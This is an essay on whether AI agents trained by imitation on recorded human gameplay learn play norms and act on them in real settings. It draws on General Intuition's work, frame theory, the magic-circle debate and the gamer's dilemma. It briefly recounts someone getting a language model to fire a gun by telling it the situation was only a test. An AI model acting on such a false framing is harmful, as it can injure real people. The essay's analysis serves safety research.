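# Play Norms in AI Agents Trained on Human Gameplay

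## Why recordings of play are used to train agents

Play norms are the standards of conduct that people hold one another to when they believe they are playing. They allow much that people would condemn elsewhere. A poker player lies about her cards, and friends in a shooting game kill one another's characters all evening and part on good terms. Developers now train AI agents, meaning software that chooses actions in response to what it perceives, on recordings of people playing video games, and some developers intend the same agents to control robots. No published experiment appears to have directly tested whether such an agent learns the norms of play along with the skill and acts on them where nobody is playing. The indirect evidence comes from the theory of play, research on players' moral choices, the theory of imitation learning and experiments on AI models.

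### General Intuition

General Intuition, a New York company, builds agents trained on human gameplay. Its sister company, Medal, lets players record and share short clips of their games. In September, *General Intuition raises another $220M at $6.2B valuation for training models* (Takahashi, 2026) reported that the company had begun to make its models available and had raised more than $650 million in total. The new valuation of $6.2 billion is nearly three times that of the previous round, and the data accounts for much of it. Medal has more than 17 million monthly users and expects three billion uploads a year, according to Mobilegamer.biz's *General Intuition raises $220m at $6.2bn valuation* (2026). OpenAI reportedly once offered $500 million, which the company turned down, according to *General Intuition raising $300M for AI trained on gaming data* (Dina, 2026).

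Medal's recorder runs in the background. When something worth keeping happens, the player presses a button and the software saves the last fifteen, thirty or sixty seconds, together with a record of what the player did. Accounts of that record differ. The Robot Report's *General Intuition raises $320M to use video game data to train robots* (2026) describes labels that capture exactly which button a player pressed and when. Medal itself describes short statements such as "Player moved forward" and "Goal was scored", and denies that they are raw key presses. Pim de Witte, who founded Medal and heads General Intuition, likewise said in an interview for Naavik's *Inside General Intuition's Push to Build Embodied AI Agents* (2025) that the recorder converts each input to an action label in memory and never keeps the key. The companies that built the recorder are probably the better guide. On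 either description, the record doesn't include why the player acted or whether anyone minded.

De Witte argues for training robots on recordings of games rather than other footage. A robot sees from its own position, but most online video shows people from the outside, so a developer has to reconstruct what the person in the video could see. The developer then has to work out what the person did, and human labellers are too slow for actions that last milliseconds. Eye movement is even harder to recover, because a film of someone in the street seldom shows where that person looked before turning. A player turns the view with the mouse, so a game recording includes where the player looked. Other projects work with less information. *NitroGen* (2026), for example, describes a game-playing model that learned from publicly available video. De Witte named Google DeepMind's SIMA as probably the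 closest project to his own.

Games also supply rare events in large numbers. In his September announcement, which Takahashi quotes, de Witte wrote that on any day the company sees "more accidents in sim than across the entire USA". Anyone building a driving system would want such material because real crashes are scarce. But the clips show how people drive when a crash sets them back a few seconds at most.

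The company trains two kinds of model. An action model takes in what is on the screen and outputs an action. A world model takes in an action and generates what would appear next, which gives agents a place to practise. Agents pick up human conduct mainly through the action models. MIRA, the company's public showcase of a world model, was trained on 10,000 hours of the car-football game Rocket League, in matches played by bots.

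In GamesBeat's *General Intuition raises $320M at $2.3B valuation for AI frontier models*, de Witte said that transfer to real machines had come much faster than the company expected. i-SCOOP's *General Intuition bets billions that video games can teach AI to act* describes one model that played a game like Fortnite on a monitor while also steering a large four-legged robot around the office from a single camera feed. Adapting the model to the robot took only eight minutes of real-world robot data, collected on the street rather than in the office, though the robot still occasionally bumped into chair legs and bins. So little extra data was needed partly because many drones, four-legged robots and robotic arms already accept a game controller. The model can therefore issue the commands it learned from players, and the machine's own software turns them into motor torque.

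These are the company's own demonstrations, and i-SCOOP cautions that nobody has settled whether transfer from simulation holds at scale. They are decent evidence that navigation skills learned largely from games can steer a physical machine, but almost no evidence about norms, because a robot moving around an office meets few situations in which a player and an employee would disagree about what is acceptable.

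De Witte spent three years in humanitarian work. According to i-SCOOP, he welcomes the use of the company's agents for search and rescue but will not have them used to harm people, and he rules out lethal autonomy partly because he thinks it would lead other countries to escalate. This commitment limits what the agents are used for. It allows a search-and-rescue robot, but how that robot treats the people it meets still depends on what its model learned.

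In the Naavik interview he also argued that the footage of shooting games in the data makes a model safer, since a developer can use it to train the model never to fire a gun in the real world. One way would be to generate scenes with guns inside a world model and train the agent there until it stops choosing to fire. He offered no measurements, and he conceded that this could never give complete certainty and that developers would need other safeguards.

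As an example, De Witte recalled that someone had got a language model to fire a gun by telling it, more or less, that this was only a test and not a real situation. He thought the model lacked the spatial understanding to see that it was looking at a gun. It seems at least as plausible that the model fired because the person had given it a false account of the situation, which could have misled even a model that recognised guns perfectly.

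### Two ways to learn from a demonstration

A demonstration is a recording of what a person saw and did, which a developer uses to train an agent. The simplest way to use one is behavioural cloning: the developer trains the agent to predict the action the person took in each recorded situation. Let o stand for what was on the screen, a for the action, and π(a | o) for the probability that the agent gives to that action in that situation. Training looks for the π that maximises the sum, over all recorded pairs, of

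log π(a | o).

Suppose a hundred clips from a driving game show players approaching the same red light, and ninety drive through while ten stop. If p is the probability the agent gives to driving through, training maximises 90 log p + 10 log(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.9. This calculation does not include the players' reasons for driving through. The trained agent will run the light nine times in ten if it chooses actions according to these probabilities, or every time if it always takes the most likely action.

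General Intuition's basic training method is in effect behavioural cloning. De Witte told Naavik that the team takes the frames of a clip and the matching sequence of actions, hides part of the sequence, and trains the model to fill it in, much as developers train language models to fill in text. He said that because the bots learn by imitation, they can be as good as the best human player but no better. The company also uses data from outside games and plans to let customers steer the agent with written instructions. It uses world models for a later stage of reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries things out and a model judges the results. At that stage, the agent learns to meet the judging model's standard instead of imitating the players.

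Inverse reinforcement learning goes from the behaviour back to the goals or values that would explain it. Ordinary reinforcement learning begins with a reward function, which is a numerical score for outcomes, and searches for behaviour that scores well. The inverse method begins with the behaviour and searches for a reward function R under which a person could hardly have done better:

average R from what the person did ≥ average R from anything else the person could have done.

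In the red-light example, waiting takes 20 seconds, and driving through hits a pedestrian figure one time in ten. Suppose R measures every penalty in seconds, with an unknown penalty c for hitting the figure. Driving through is the better choice only if c/10 is at most 20, so c is at most 200. If the player drives through, a learner that wrongly treats the figure as a person will infer that the player considers an injury no worse than a 200-second delay. A learner that treats the figure as software can infer nothing about the player's regard for people from the same button presses.

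The two methods can lead to different behavior in new situations. At a real junction that looks like the one in the game, but where driving through would hit someone half the time, the cloned agent drives on because the view is familiar. An agent that inferred c = 150 calculates an average penalty of 75 seconds for driving on and 20 for waiting, so it stops. If the risk were one in ten, the same agent would compare 15 seconds with 20 and drive on. Inferred values can therefore restrain an agent where copied actions would not, but a mistake in the inference carries over to every situation the agent encounters.

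### Norms, licence and skill

A norm is a standard of acceptable conduct that people in a group expect one another to follow, and they blame those who do not. A mere regularity carries no such expectation or blame. Most players of a shooting game may reload behind cover, for example, but a player who reloads in the open wrongs nobody. The ninety clips at the red light establish a regularity, but they do not show whether the players regarded running the light as permissible or never thought about it.

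Which norms apply depends on the frame, the shared understanding of what kind of activity is going on, such as play, work or a test. A play norm holds among people who take themselves to be playing, and an everyday norm holds outside play. A licence is the permission a play frame gives for an act that would be wrong outside it. The standard example is bluffing at poker, since the same lie told to a business partner about money would be fraud. Play norms also forbid some acts and require others. A poker player may not look at her neighbour's hand, and she must pay what she loses.

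Poker also involves skills that are useful outside the game, such as estimating odds, which insurers do too. An agent that learned from thousands of recorded hands might acquire the readiness to deceive that the game permits. It might instead pick up the honesty with which players settle their debts, or learn little beyond the odds. An observer could not tell from a high win rate which of these had happened.

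An agent imports a play norm when it acts on that norm in a setting where the everyday norm applies. The definition concerns only conduct, so a delivery robot that shoves pedestrians aside because players barge through crowds of software-controlled figures has imported a play norm, whether or not its network contains anything like the concept of a game. General Intuition's robot did not import a play norm when it bumped into a chair leg, because the bump came from clumsiness rather than from anything games permit.

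### The argument

The case for expecting import has four premises.

1. Players do things in games that they would not do elsewhere.
2. The recording leaves out what made those acts acceptable.
3. The learner copies conduct as a function of what was recorded.
4. People later use the agent in settings that resemble the recorded ones but where everyday norms apply.

The conclusion is that the agent will act on play norms in those settings.

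A person's action a depends on both the scene o and the frame, so p(a | o, play) describes how a player acts and p(a | o, everyday) describes how the same person acts elsewhere. Premise 1 is that these differ for some scenes. If the recordings contain o and a but not the frame, and all of them come from play, then a perfect behavioural cloning agent will learn p(a | o, play) and apply it whenever it observes o, whatever the frame. It will produce the player's action on a real street if it processes the scene as similar to a recorded one. This similarity may not match a person's judgement, because the network may respond to a difference in texture or lighting between scenes that look alike to a person, or treat scenes as alike that a person would see as different.

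General Intuition's circumstances give the argument some initial plausibility. A thirty-second clip usually begins long after the player chose the game and agreed to play with friends, so it leaves out most of what established the frame. The company's customers include robotics firms, and one intended use is sending four-legged robots into hazardous places. De Witte told Naavik that for robotics he prefers realistic-looking games that let the player roam freely, without the on-screen prompts and assisted aiming common in mobile games, because the real world has no such aids. Choosing games this way produces better training data for robots, but it also leaves fewer visible differences between the game and the real world.

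Any of the four premises can fail. Players may behave in games much as they do elsewhere, or hold back from cruelty even towards figures they know to be software. A recording may contain more evidence that the scene is a game than the argument assumes, such as a health bar in the corner of the picture, and a network can use that evidence. The learner may do something other than copy, as when developers add reinforcement learning. Recordings also don't all have to come from play. GamesBeat reports that General Intuition's jobs platform, Nerve, pays gamers for work that can include operating robots remotely. People who do this are working rather than playing, even though they use a controller.

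Where the agent is used also matters. Its owners may confine it to tasks where play norms and everyday norms require the same behavior, such as not driving into walls. Or the setting may be so unlike any game that the agent does not use the habits it copied. Then the argument is no reason to expect the agent to follow play norms, but the recordings are no reason to expect it to follow everyday norms either.

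## What makes an act play, and the debate over the magic circle

The case for import assumes that the same movement can be an attack on one occasion and part of a game on another. "A Theory of Play and Fantasy" (1955), by the anthropologist Gregory Bateson, gives the classic account of how this is possible; he reprinted it in *Steps to an Ecology of Mind* (1972). In his example, when one dog nips another in play, the nip stands for a bite but not for what a bite would stand for, such as hostility.

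Playing dogs need a way to tell a nip from the start of a bite, because the two look much alike. Animals give signs that express their mood directly, and they also imitate those signs in play, in threats and in histrionics. Bateson argued that they must therefore also have signals, such as "This is play", that let the receiver tell the imitation from the original. Dogs give this signal by bowing, front legs down and tail up, before a chase. Bateson called such signals metacommunicative, meaning that they communicate how to take other communication.

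A frame, in Bateson's sense, is the set of messages or meaningful actions that the parties exchange over a limited period and interpret on shared premises. He compared it to a picture frame, because people interpret a painting differently from the wallpaper around it. Unlike a wooden picture frame, he thought, the play frame is psychological, but it is real enough to affect what the players do even when they are not conscious of it.

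Bateson also thought the message "This is play" was paradoxical. It amounts to "All statements within this frame are untrue", which is itself a statement within the frame. If it is true then it is false, as with Epimenides, the Cretan who said that Cretans always lie. Strictly, if the statement is false, it follows only that some statement in the frame is true, not that all are. Bateson admitted this gap and attributed it to a dreamlike level of thought that does not distinguish "some" from "all". The idea of a frame does not depend on the paradox, which mainly shows that players half believe in what they are doing and often need reminding that it is a game.

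Some responses occur regardless of the frame. Bateson mentions the cinemagoer who feels the same terror when a spear flies out of a 3D screen as a real spear would have caused. A player's reluctance to hurt a character she knows is software may likewise be an ordinary response to something unreal.

Bateson's remarks on lost frames bear most directly on recordings. He believed that patients with schizophrenia leave out the words "as if", then tell and act on a metaphor as though it were literal. Whatever its merits as psychiatry, the description fits a clip of two friends fighting that leaves out their agreement to play. Bateson also imagined two people who stop a game of canasta to discuss the rules, then continue under new ones. A recording of their moves would leave out the discussion. Kittens and otters change their games by trying something new while playing. A recording would show the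 new move, but a viewer would have to work out from the other animal's response that it was a proposal.

### Goffman's frames and Suits's lusory attitude

The sociologist Erving Goffman borrowed the idea of a frame from Bateson but treated it as a property of the whole gathering rather than of one mind. In 1961 he wrote that a game puts a frame around events, which determines "the type of 'sense' that will be accorded everything within the frame". *In Defence of a Magic Circle*, by the game researcher Jaakko Stenros, explains how Goffman thought this worked. Rules of irrelevance determine what the players ignore, so they treat a chess set the same way whether it is cardboard or gold. Transformation rules determine what form outside facts take when they enter the game, as when a respected member of a group receives a better character in a role-playing game.

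Goffman's *Frame Analysis* (1974) has more exact terms. A primary framework is people's understanding of what is really going on. A keying is a systematic change to that understanding that everyone involved openly acknowledges. A fire drill, for example, is a keying of an escape from a burning building. A fabrication also changes what is going on, but some of the people involved arrange it to give others a false belief about what is happening.

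Poker players may bluff because the game is a keying, in which everyone at the table knows that the others may bluff. A card sharp who marks the deck is carrying out a fabrication, and his victims can fairly complain of fraud. No keying permits a delivery robot to shove pedestrians aside, because the pedestrians never acknowledged one.

More than one frame can apply at once. In Goffman's example, a bowler takes a bad shot, then turns round and pulls a face to let his companions know that he usually does better. He bowls as part of the game but pulls the face as part of the evening out. A log of players' on-screen actions in a video game would include the equivalent shot but not the face.

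In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits argued that playing a game requires a "lusory attitude", which means accepting the rules just because they make the activity possible. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but puts up with clubs and bunkers because without such restrictions there would be no golf. Players may have other motives too, but even a professional who competes for money has to take the rules seriously for the game to happen. Suits allowed that such a professional is playing a game but is not "playing", if that word means doing something only for its own sake.

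The lusory attitude explains why players accept restrictions, such as saving up for a sword in a fantasy game instead of typing a code to get one free. It doesn't explain why it is acceptable for the same player to rob a shop for the sword. Bateson and Goffman explain this better, because in their accounts the act inside the play frame represents a robbery but isn't one.

### From Huizinga to *Rules of Play*

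The dispute over the magic circle is about how far such a frame separates a game from the rest of life. The phrase comes from *Homo Ludens* (1938), by the Dutch historian Johan Huizinga, who claimed that all play happens in a playground that people mark off beforehand, physically or in thought. His examples included arenas, card tables, the magic circle, temples, stages and courts of justice. He grouped them together because special rules hold in all of them and he could find no formal difference between play and ritual. The phrase itself hardly mattered to him, and the game designer Eric Zimmerman, in *Jerked Around by the Magic Circle*, counts only six uses of it in the English edition.

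Readers disagree about how much separation Huizinga meant. Aupers, in *Spiritual Play*, considers "hermetically sealed boundaries" central to the theory, and Huizinga did write that play stands outside ordinary life as something "not serious". Zimmerman points out that the book closes with a passionate argument against a strict separation between games and life. The courts in Huizinga's list seem to support Zimmerman's reading. A courtroom has its own rules, costumes and forms of address, but a defendant tried there can be sent to prison for twenty years, so such places can be set apart and still affect life outside them.

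Huizinga also distinguished the cheat from the spoilsport. A cheat who moves a chess piece while her opponent looks away breaks the rules but still depends on the magic circle, because she gains nothing unless he keeps following the rules. A spoilsport destroys the circle, for example by sweeping the pieces onto the floor.

Katie Salen and Zimmerman turned the phrase into a concept in *Rules of Play*, a game design textbook. In extracts published as *This Is Not a Game* (2003), they use it for "a special place in time and space created by a game". Their reason is that objects and actions acquire new meanings when a game begins. A backgammon set on a coffee table is an ornament, and it hardly matters if a piece is moved or missing. Once two friends sit down to play, the position of every piece matters, the rules govern every move, and quietly shifting a piece is cheating.

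Salen and Zimmerman called the magic circle fragile and in need of constant maintenance, and they described games whose designers blur it on purpose. In Assassin, players hunt one another with dart guns for days or weeks in the middle of ordinary life. A web game that promoted the film *A.I.* had no page announcing that the content was fiction, and its characters telephoned players at home. But one sentence in their textbook describes the circle as "enclosed and separate from the real world". Stenros thinks this unfortunate wording, which doesn't match the rest of their account, drew much of the later criticism.

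In *The Almost-Magic Circle*, a chapter of his 2005 book on online worlds, the economist Edward Castronova proposed a softer boundary, a membrane between such worlds and the Earth. The membrane holds an online world together but still lets things through, as people bring their money, attitudes and friendships with them. The metaphor's weakness is that it doesn't specify what gets through or in what form. Goffman had used the same word in 1961, and his transformation rules at least outlined an answer.

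### The objections of Malaby and Consalvo

The anthropologist Thomas Malaby argued in "Beyond Play" (2007) that scholars were wrong to treat games as a kind of play, and play as separate from ordinary life, safe and pleasurable. He had done fieldwork among backgammon gamblers in Greece, who could lose real money in an evening. According to Stenros, Malaby thought his argument also applied to games without gambling, because players still risk their status and relationships. But he accepted that games are "relatively separate", to a degree that varies with the culture.

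The best reply is that a game can have consequences as serious as any in ordinary life and still change what people may do to one another. Someone who loses money at backgammon really is poorer at the end of the night, but the winner has not wronged him by taking it, as she would have if she had taken it from his coat.

Malaby's later essay *Game as Cultural Form, Play as Disposition* suggests that it is more useful to think of play as a disposition, a way of approaching the world, than as an activity. If so, footage of a game does not necessarily show play. Someone who repeats the same easy fight for six hours because a customer will pay for the finished character may be no more playful than someone doing any other routine job.

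Consalvo (2009), in *There is No Magic Circle*, opens with a scene from the online game *Final Fantasy XI*. A crowd of players slapped, poked and shouted at a character called Kofgood, whom they accused of selling the game's currency for real money. They used gestures in the game to punish a trade made outside it, because they thought such trading was ruining the game's economy. Consalvo concludes that the ordinary rules of life do apply in games, "in addition to, in competition with, other rules".

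Much of her evidence comes from interviews with players about cheating. They disagreed about what counted as cheating and when it was acceptable, in both single-player and multiplayer games. One kind of player used cheat codes only after finishing a game once without help. Another said he cheated in multiplayer games because everyone else was cheating and they all knew it. Most felt they owed someone an explanation, if only themselves, which suggests they did not believe that ordinary standards stop when a game starts.

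Her other main case, a warning for anyone who trains agents on recordings, is the Glider, a program for *World of Warcraft* that moved a character along a preset path, killing, skinning and looting without a player at the controls. Blizzard, the company that makes the game, considered it a breach of the terms of service and sued. Some users meant to sell the character, while others had already played through the tedious early levels several times and wanted to skip them. Other players might kill the automated characters in reprisal, or welcome them for clearing away dangerous monsters.

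Consalvo argues that nobody can understand such conduct without asking about the reasons and circumstances behind it. Behavioural cloning can learn about these only from what the screen shows. A recording of a session run by the bot Glider would not even contain a person's decisions, though the character would appear to be hunting like any other.

She proposes replacing the circle with frames, using a version of the idea that the sociologist Gary Alan Fine developed in the 1980s by studying role-playing gamers. The players he studied moved rapidly between common-sense knowledge, the rules of the game and what their characters would know in the fantasy world. A ringing telephone could take a player back to daily life in a moment, and a joke about real events could enter the game.

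Defenders of the magic circle can accept nearly all of this. Ordinary rules can compete with a game's rules only if the game has introduced rules of its own, and it makes sense to ask when those rules apply and to whom.

### The replies of Juul, Zimmerman and Stenros

Juul (2008), in *The Magic Circle and the Puzzle Piece*, uses a family dinner to show how playing a game changes which behavior is acceptable. It is extremely rude to snatch the salt away from someone reaching for it. But when the same two people play Ludo later that evening, it is socially acceptable for one to capture the other's final piece, even though this also obstructs the other person's goal. Juul uses "magic circle" for the boundary at which the norms of game-playing take effect. He adds that critics often fault Huizinga, Salen and Zimmerman for neglecting the social nature of games, even though all three had stressed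 it.

The boundary is imperfect because players care about several things at once. A player who could take that last piece may want to win, but she may also want to keep the game interesting or avoid a quarrel. Players who are ahead often handicap themselves to keep the outcome uncertain, and an employee may prefer to lose to the boss. Juul therefore refuses to say in advance how separate games are, and concludes that the magic circle is "the boundary that players negotiate". Almost anything can turn out to be relevant. For example, designers of online games for Asian internet cafés needed simple controls because customers often had a drink or a cigarette in one hand.

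Families who play Ludo rarely discuss whether captures are fair, so a critic could ask where the negotiating happens. Juul's claim is plausible if negotiation includes unspoken expectations that people notice only when somebody breaks them. If so, a recording of a game that goes smoothly will show little of what the players expected.

Zimmerman goes further and denies that anyone ever held the view under attack. When he and a visitor start a game of chess, the pieces take on new meanings, but an existing friendship still affects how the two of them behave. He regards the circle as a tool for designers and values it for its usefulness rather than its truth. Asked whether it exists, he answers yes and no. He also concedes that he cites no examples of the criticism he complains about. His defence protects the concept but also weakens it, because if people can treat the circle as open or closed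 to suit their purpose, it predicts nothing about how players behave.

Stenros has a more useful reply, because he separates three boundaries that the debate had treated as one. A psychological bubble is one person's feeling of safety in a playful state of mind, whether or not she is actually safe. The magic circle is a social contract, explicit or implicit, among people who play together. An arena is a site or product that a culture recognises as meant for play, such as an empty tennis court or a game still in its box. The three often coincide, but one can end while another remains. For example, a tired footballer who just wants the match to end has lost the playful state of mind but is still bound by the social contract to play fairly.

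Outsiders can recognise the contract too. Stenros cites the legal scholar Greg Lastowka, who notes that the law accepts violence in a boxing ring and that courts do not review a referee's rulings. This is good evidence that a game can change what people may do to one another, but these sports have long histories and public rules, and players of a new video game may have nothing as definite.

On this account, the people present create the magic circle, so it does not come with the game product. A recording of a video game would therefore show the arena in detail but very little of the contract. The contract may also include terms about what people may conclude from the game. Stenros quotes the Finnish role-player Toni Sihvonen, who held that nobody should draw conclusions about a player from the character's actions. Someone who applied inverse reinforcement learning to role-play without knowing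 about this agreement would draw those conclusions.

Gordon Calleja and Michael Liebe object that in video games the program fixes most of what a player can do, so players have no rules to agree on. Stenros answers that athletes can't ignore gravity either, that video games have social rules as well as programmed ones, and that the objection leaves out the player. He seems right, since being able to shoot a teammate in a game does not by itself mean that a player is allowed to.

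His account is harder to apply to what the performance scholar Richard Schechner calls dark play, in which some of the people involved may not know that anyone is playing. A practical joker can feel playful without any agreement with the victim. Schechner thought the metaphor of a "frame" was too rigid for such cases and preferred "net".

### What an observer could learn from a recorded robbery

Suppose someone playing a fantasy game alone at home needs a healing potion that costs fifty coins, but she has only ten. She draws her sword, the shopkeeper cowers, and she takes the potion and leaves. The shopkeeper is a non-player character, controlled by software rather than a person. An observer who sees a clip of this wants to know what the player thinks is acceptable in a real shop.

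If the circle is sealed, the observer can learn very little. Zimmerman is probably right that hardly anyone has claimed that the circle is in fact sealed, but some writers have come close to presenting a sealed circle as an ideal. The philosopher Kurt Riezler wrote in 1941 that cause and effect are not supposed to connect play with ordinary life, and that players disregard any connections that remain. Roger Caillois, a French theorist of games, insisted in 1958 that players ought to keep the two apart, and he blamed cheats and professionals for corrupting play. On this view, the robbery is evidence only of what the player considers acceptable in this game, so p(rob | shop, play) gives the observer no information about p(rob | shop, everyday). An agent that copied the robbery in a real shop would clearly be importing a play norm.

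Bateson's cinemagoer is a difficulty for this view because the terror was real. Another difficulty is the unease many players feel about certain acts even when the only victim is software. Philosophers discuss this as the gamer's dilemma.

If there is no magic circle, the two probabilities are equal, and the clip shows a woman who would rob a shop. The mapping principle is researchers' name for the general expectation that people behave in games as they do outside them. Someone who accepted it without exception would worry about the players themselves rather than about import, because players would have no special standards for an agent to carry away. For robbery, though, the prediction is hard to believe, since many people who rob shopkeepers in games don't rob real ones.

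Neither Malaby nor Consalvo is committed to it. If ordinary rules compete with others, as Consalvo holds, we would expect the player's actions to show traces of the everyday norm. She might look for another way to earn forty coins, or she might rob the shop to see what happens, then reload a saved game and pay. An observer could learn a good deal from such traces but less from their absence, because the player may have seen the shopkeeper as an obstacle in a puzzle and never as someone she could wrong.

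If the boundary is negotiated, the answer depends on the group and the moment. The probability to estimate is then p(rob | shop, play, g, m), where g is the people whose expectations the player recognises and m is the point she has reached in the game or the evening. The group can matter even when a person plays alone and seems to have nobody to negotiate with. Stenros admits that the magic circle is more useful for social play, but he applies it to single-player games too, because society recognises them as having special meanings. The player may also have an audience in mind, especially if she saves the clip to share with friends. The moment can matter even when nobody is watching, as it did for the player who would use cheat codes only after finishing the game once.

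In a hypothetical thousand visits to the shop, 400 are by players going through the story for the first time, who all pay. The other 600 are by players who have finished it before and are curious, and half of them rob the shopkeeper. The overall robbery rate is 30%, which describes neither group. An agent that trains on all the visits and can't tell from the screen which group a player is in will learn the 30% rate. Saved clips could distort the rate further. If players save every robbery but only one purchase in ten, there will be 300 clips of robberies and 70 of purchases, so about 81% will show a robbery.

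The idea of a negotiated boundary fits the evidence best. It allows for the Ludo piece and the boxing ring, where a game changes what is acceptable, and also for Kofgood's accusers and the cheats who felt they had to explain themselves. But it gives an observer no fixed rule for inferring an everyday norm from a clip. If the same shop were on a shared server and belonged to another player, the picture and the key presses might be identical, but the owner would lose a potion worth fifty coins. Whether she could complain of theft would depend on what the people on that server had accepted. In *EVE Online*, a space game well known for permitting betrayal, many players would blame her for not hiring guards.

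## Which acts in a game would be wrong outside it

Sorting recorded acts by who suffers from them and what that person agreed to makes cases like the stolen potion easier to judge. Some acts are plain movement and tool use, with no moral content. Some do fictional harm to a non-player character, and some harm another player in ways the game permits. A few use the game to do real harm to another person.

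### What gives the licence

Plain movement, such as climbing a ladder, steering round a pillar or opening a door with a key, is acceptable outside a game as well as in one, because the permission for it never came from play. The same is true of moving about for no purpose. *The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments* (Świechowski and Ślęzak, 2025) gives the example of a *Diablo* character who leaves a trail of ice, which players may use to draw shapes on the ground. A robot could also trace patterns on a warehouse floor, unless it left the floor wet and a worker slipped. Outside the game, the robot has to allow for people who can fall and objects that somebody owns.

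Some acts are acceptable in a game because the harm is fictional. A player of *Grand Theft Auto V* may run over a pedestrian because there is no victim, but that reason doesn't apply on a real street. In many adventure games, players smash every crate they pass in case there is something useful inside, and a robot with this habit would wreck parcels in a depot. With software agents, it can be harder to notice when an act is no longer harmless. An agent that has learned to give false answers to non-player characters may do the same when its owner asks it to get a refund from a shop's automated help desk. It is still lying to software, but now a shop loses money.

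Acts that a game permits can still harm its players. A player who falls for a bluff loses her chips, and a player whose ally attacks him in a strategy game may lose an evening's work. These acts are permissible because both players consented by joining a game in which they knew this could happen. Likewise, a robot that bluffs at poker does not wrong opponents who know it may bluff, but it has no such excuse for lying to a stranger who is buying a used car.

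Doing real harm to another player is wrong inside a game as well as outside it. A player who threatens another over the voice channel or publishes her address is harassing her, because she agreed only to let others shoot at her character. An agent that copied this conduct would have learned from people who were breaking a play norm, rather than carrying one outside the game.

Players also hold back where no rule requires it. Świechowski and Ślęzak describe a match in *Tactical Troops: Anthracite Shift*, where each side commands up to four soldiers. The computer player had two soldiers left and its human opponent had one. One of the computer player's soldiers was in the other's line of fire, but the computer player shot anyway, killing both that soldier and the opponent's and winning the match. Świechowski and Ślęzak report that people rarely do this, but give no count. The computer player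 chose its moves by searching ahead and scoring the results, and had not learned from human players. An agent that imitated people would probably have shown more restraint in this case.

### The gamer's dilemma

If the lack of a victim were enough to permit fictional harm, it would permit all fictional harm, and most people don't believe that. The philosopher Morgan Luck turned this into a puzzle. As Luck (2009), in *The gamer's dilemma*, observes, virtual murder hardly raises an eyebrow, and some would call it no worse than taking a pawn in chess. But no real child suffers in a simulation of child abuse either. Later writers set out the puzzle as three claims:

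1. Virtual murder is morally permissible.
2. There is no morally relevant difference between virtual murder and virtual child molestation.
3. Virtual child molestation is morally impermissible.

*A New Solution to the Gamer's Dilemma* (Ali, 2015) defines a virtual act as one that a player performs, through her character, on a computer-controlled character. The act is virtual murder if it would have been murder had the game's world been real. Under these definitions, the dilemma is entirely about fictional harm.

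Three claims about acts in games each seem plausible. The first is that virtual murder is permissible, because nobody dies. The second is that virtual murder and virtual molestation are morally alike, because neither has a victim. The third is that virtual molestation is wrong, and a strong and widely shared reaction supports this claim. If the first two are true, the third must be false.

Many replies look for a moral difference between virtual murder and virtual molestation. Virtual molestation might do more to encourage real abuse than virtual murder does to encourage real murder, but there is little evidence either way. Christopher Bartel argues that virtual molestation is itself child pornography and so a real wrong. His critics answer that much of what makes child pornography wrong is the abuse of real children to produce it. In a later paper, Luck proposed that some wrongs are too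 grave for anyone to treat lightly, even in fiction, and that murder in a game is not one of them. This describes people's reaction well but doesn't explain why murder should count as less grave.

Others deny that the intuitions hold up. Ali argues that whether the acts are wrong depends on context. Both may be acceptable in a storytelling game that gives the player little choice, as they are in a serious novel, but both may be wrong in a simulation where the player freely chooses cruelty. Luck replies that this leaves out competitive games such as *Counter-Strike*, where people might well accept the killing and reject the abuse. *Is It Distinctively Wrong to Simulate Doing Wrong?* argues that virtual murder is wrong too, because simulating a wrong is itself wrong, whatever it does to the player's character or later behaviour. This view is consistent, but it implies that an enormous number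 of people are doing wrong when they seem to hurt nobody.

Thomas Montefiore and Paul Formosa resist the dilemma. They imagine a game with a murder mode and a molestation mode that are otherwise identical. Over ten levels, both modes become more realistic and give the player more freedom. Montefiore and Formosa expect players to accept both modes at the crudest levels, reject both at the most realistic, and accept only the murder mode at some levels in between. They suspect that this difference comes from convention rather than morality, because games since *Space Invaders* have shown so much justified killing that players now tolerate unjustified killing too. Nobody has run this test, so the levels at which players would object are guesses.

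Luck has replied that players are just as relaxed about other wrongs. In *The Sims* they can wall a character into a room with no door for years. This bothers few people, yet games have no long tradition of justified imprisonment that could explain why. The objection is a good one. A broader convention might also cover imprisonment and theft, but someone would then have to explain why it excludes sexual violence.

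The disagreement matters for learning from recordings because each side explains the same killings differently. If players are following a convention of the genre, their kills reveal little about their moral views, but if they have judged that killing a software figure is harmless, their kills reflect a belief about victims that would also stop them from killing real people. Under either explanation, the recordings contain little evidence of where players would stop, because hardly any popular game offers the acts they would refuse. An agent trained on such games would see a vast number of killings and almost no one refusing to do something worse.

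Montefiore and Formosa (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet the Gamer's Dilemma*, argue that the debate's focus on extreme content has drawn attention away from the ethics of game systems. A clip of someone buying her twentieth box of random prizes shows no virtual crime, though the game's design may have taken advantage of her. An agent that copied her would spend its owner's money on these boxes.

### Athletes and "game reasoning"

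Psychologists have asked athletes to judge similar cases. In *Divergence in Moral Reasoning About Sport and Everyday Life*, Bredemeier and Shields (1984) gave hypothetical dilemmas, some set in sport and others in everyday life, to 120 basketball players, swimmers and non-athletes at high schools and colleges. In this line of research, they rated answers on a scheme by the psychologist Norma Haan. At the lowest level, people think mainly of their own interests. At the next, they give way to other people's interests, and at the highest, they look for a balance that suits everyone.

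People gave more self-centred answers about sport than about everyday life. Bredemeier and Shields called this "game reasoning". Later researchers usually call it bracketed morality, because people seem to set aside their ordinary standards while they play. Non-athletes made the same shift as athletes, so years of competition can't be the whole explanation. Merely imagining a sporting situation seems to have been enough to cause the shift.

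It is doubtful whether the shift amounts to less mature reasoning. A chess player who concentrates on winning has not forgotten her opponent's interests, because he came for a contest, and giving away her queen out of pity would spoil it. Bredemeier and Shields knew that different places allow different conduct, as a stadium allows shouting that a shop does not, but they thought sport also changed the reasoning itself. The interviews fit equally well with the simpler view that people believe a fair game entitles both sides to pursue their own success.

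The athletes also recognised limits. In interviews that Bredemeier and Shields discussed in 1986, all but one accepted mild aggression as legitimate. The two researchers proposed that any mature person would nonetheless rule out acts meant to cause an injury that would affect the victim's life after the match, and deliberately hurting someone in a way unrelated to the skills of the game. On this account, a hard tackle for the ball may be acceptable, but an elbow in the face while the ball is at the other end is not.

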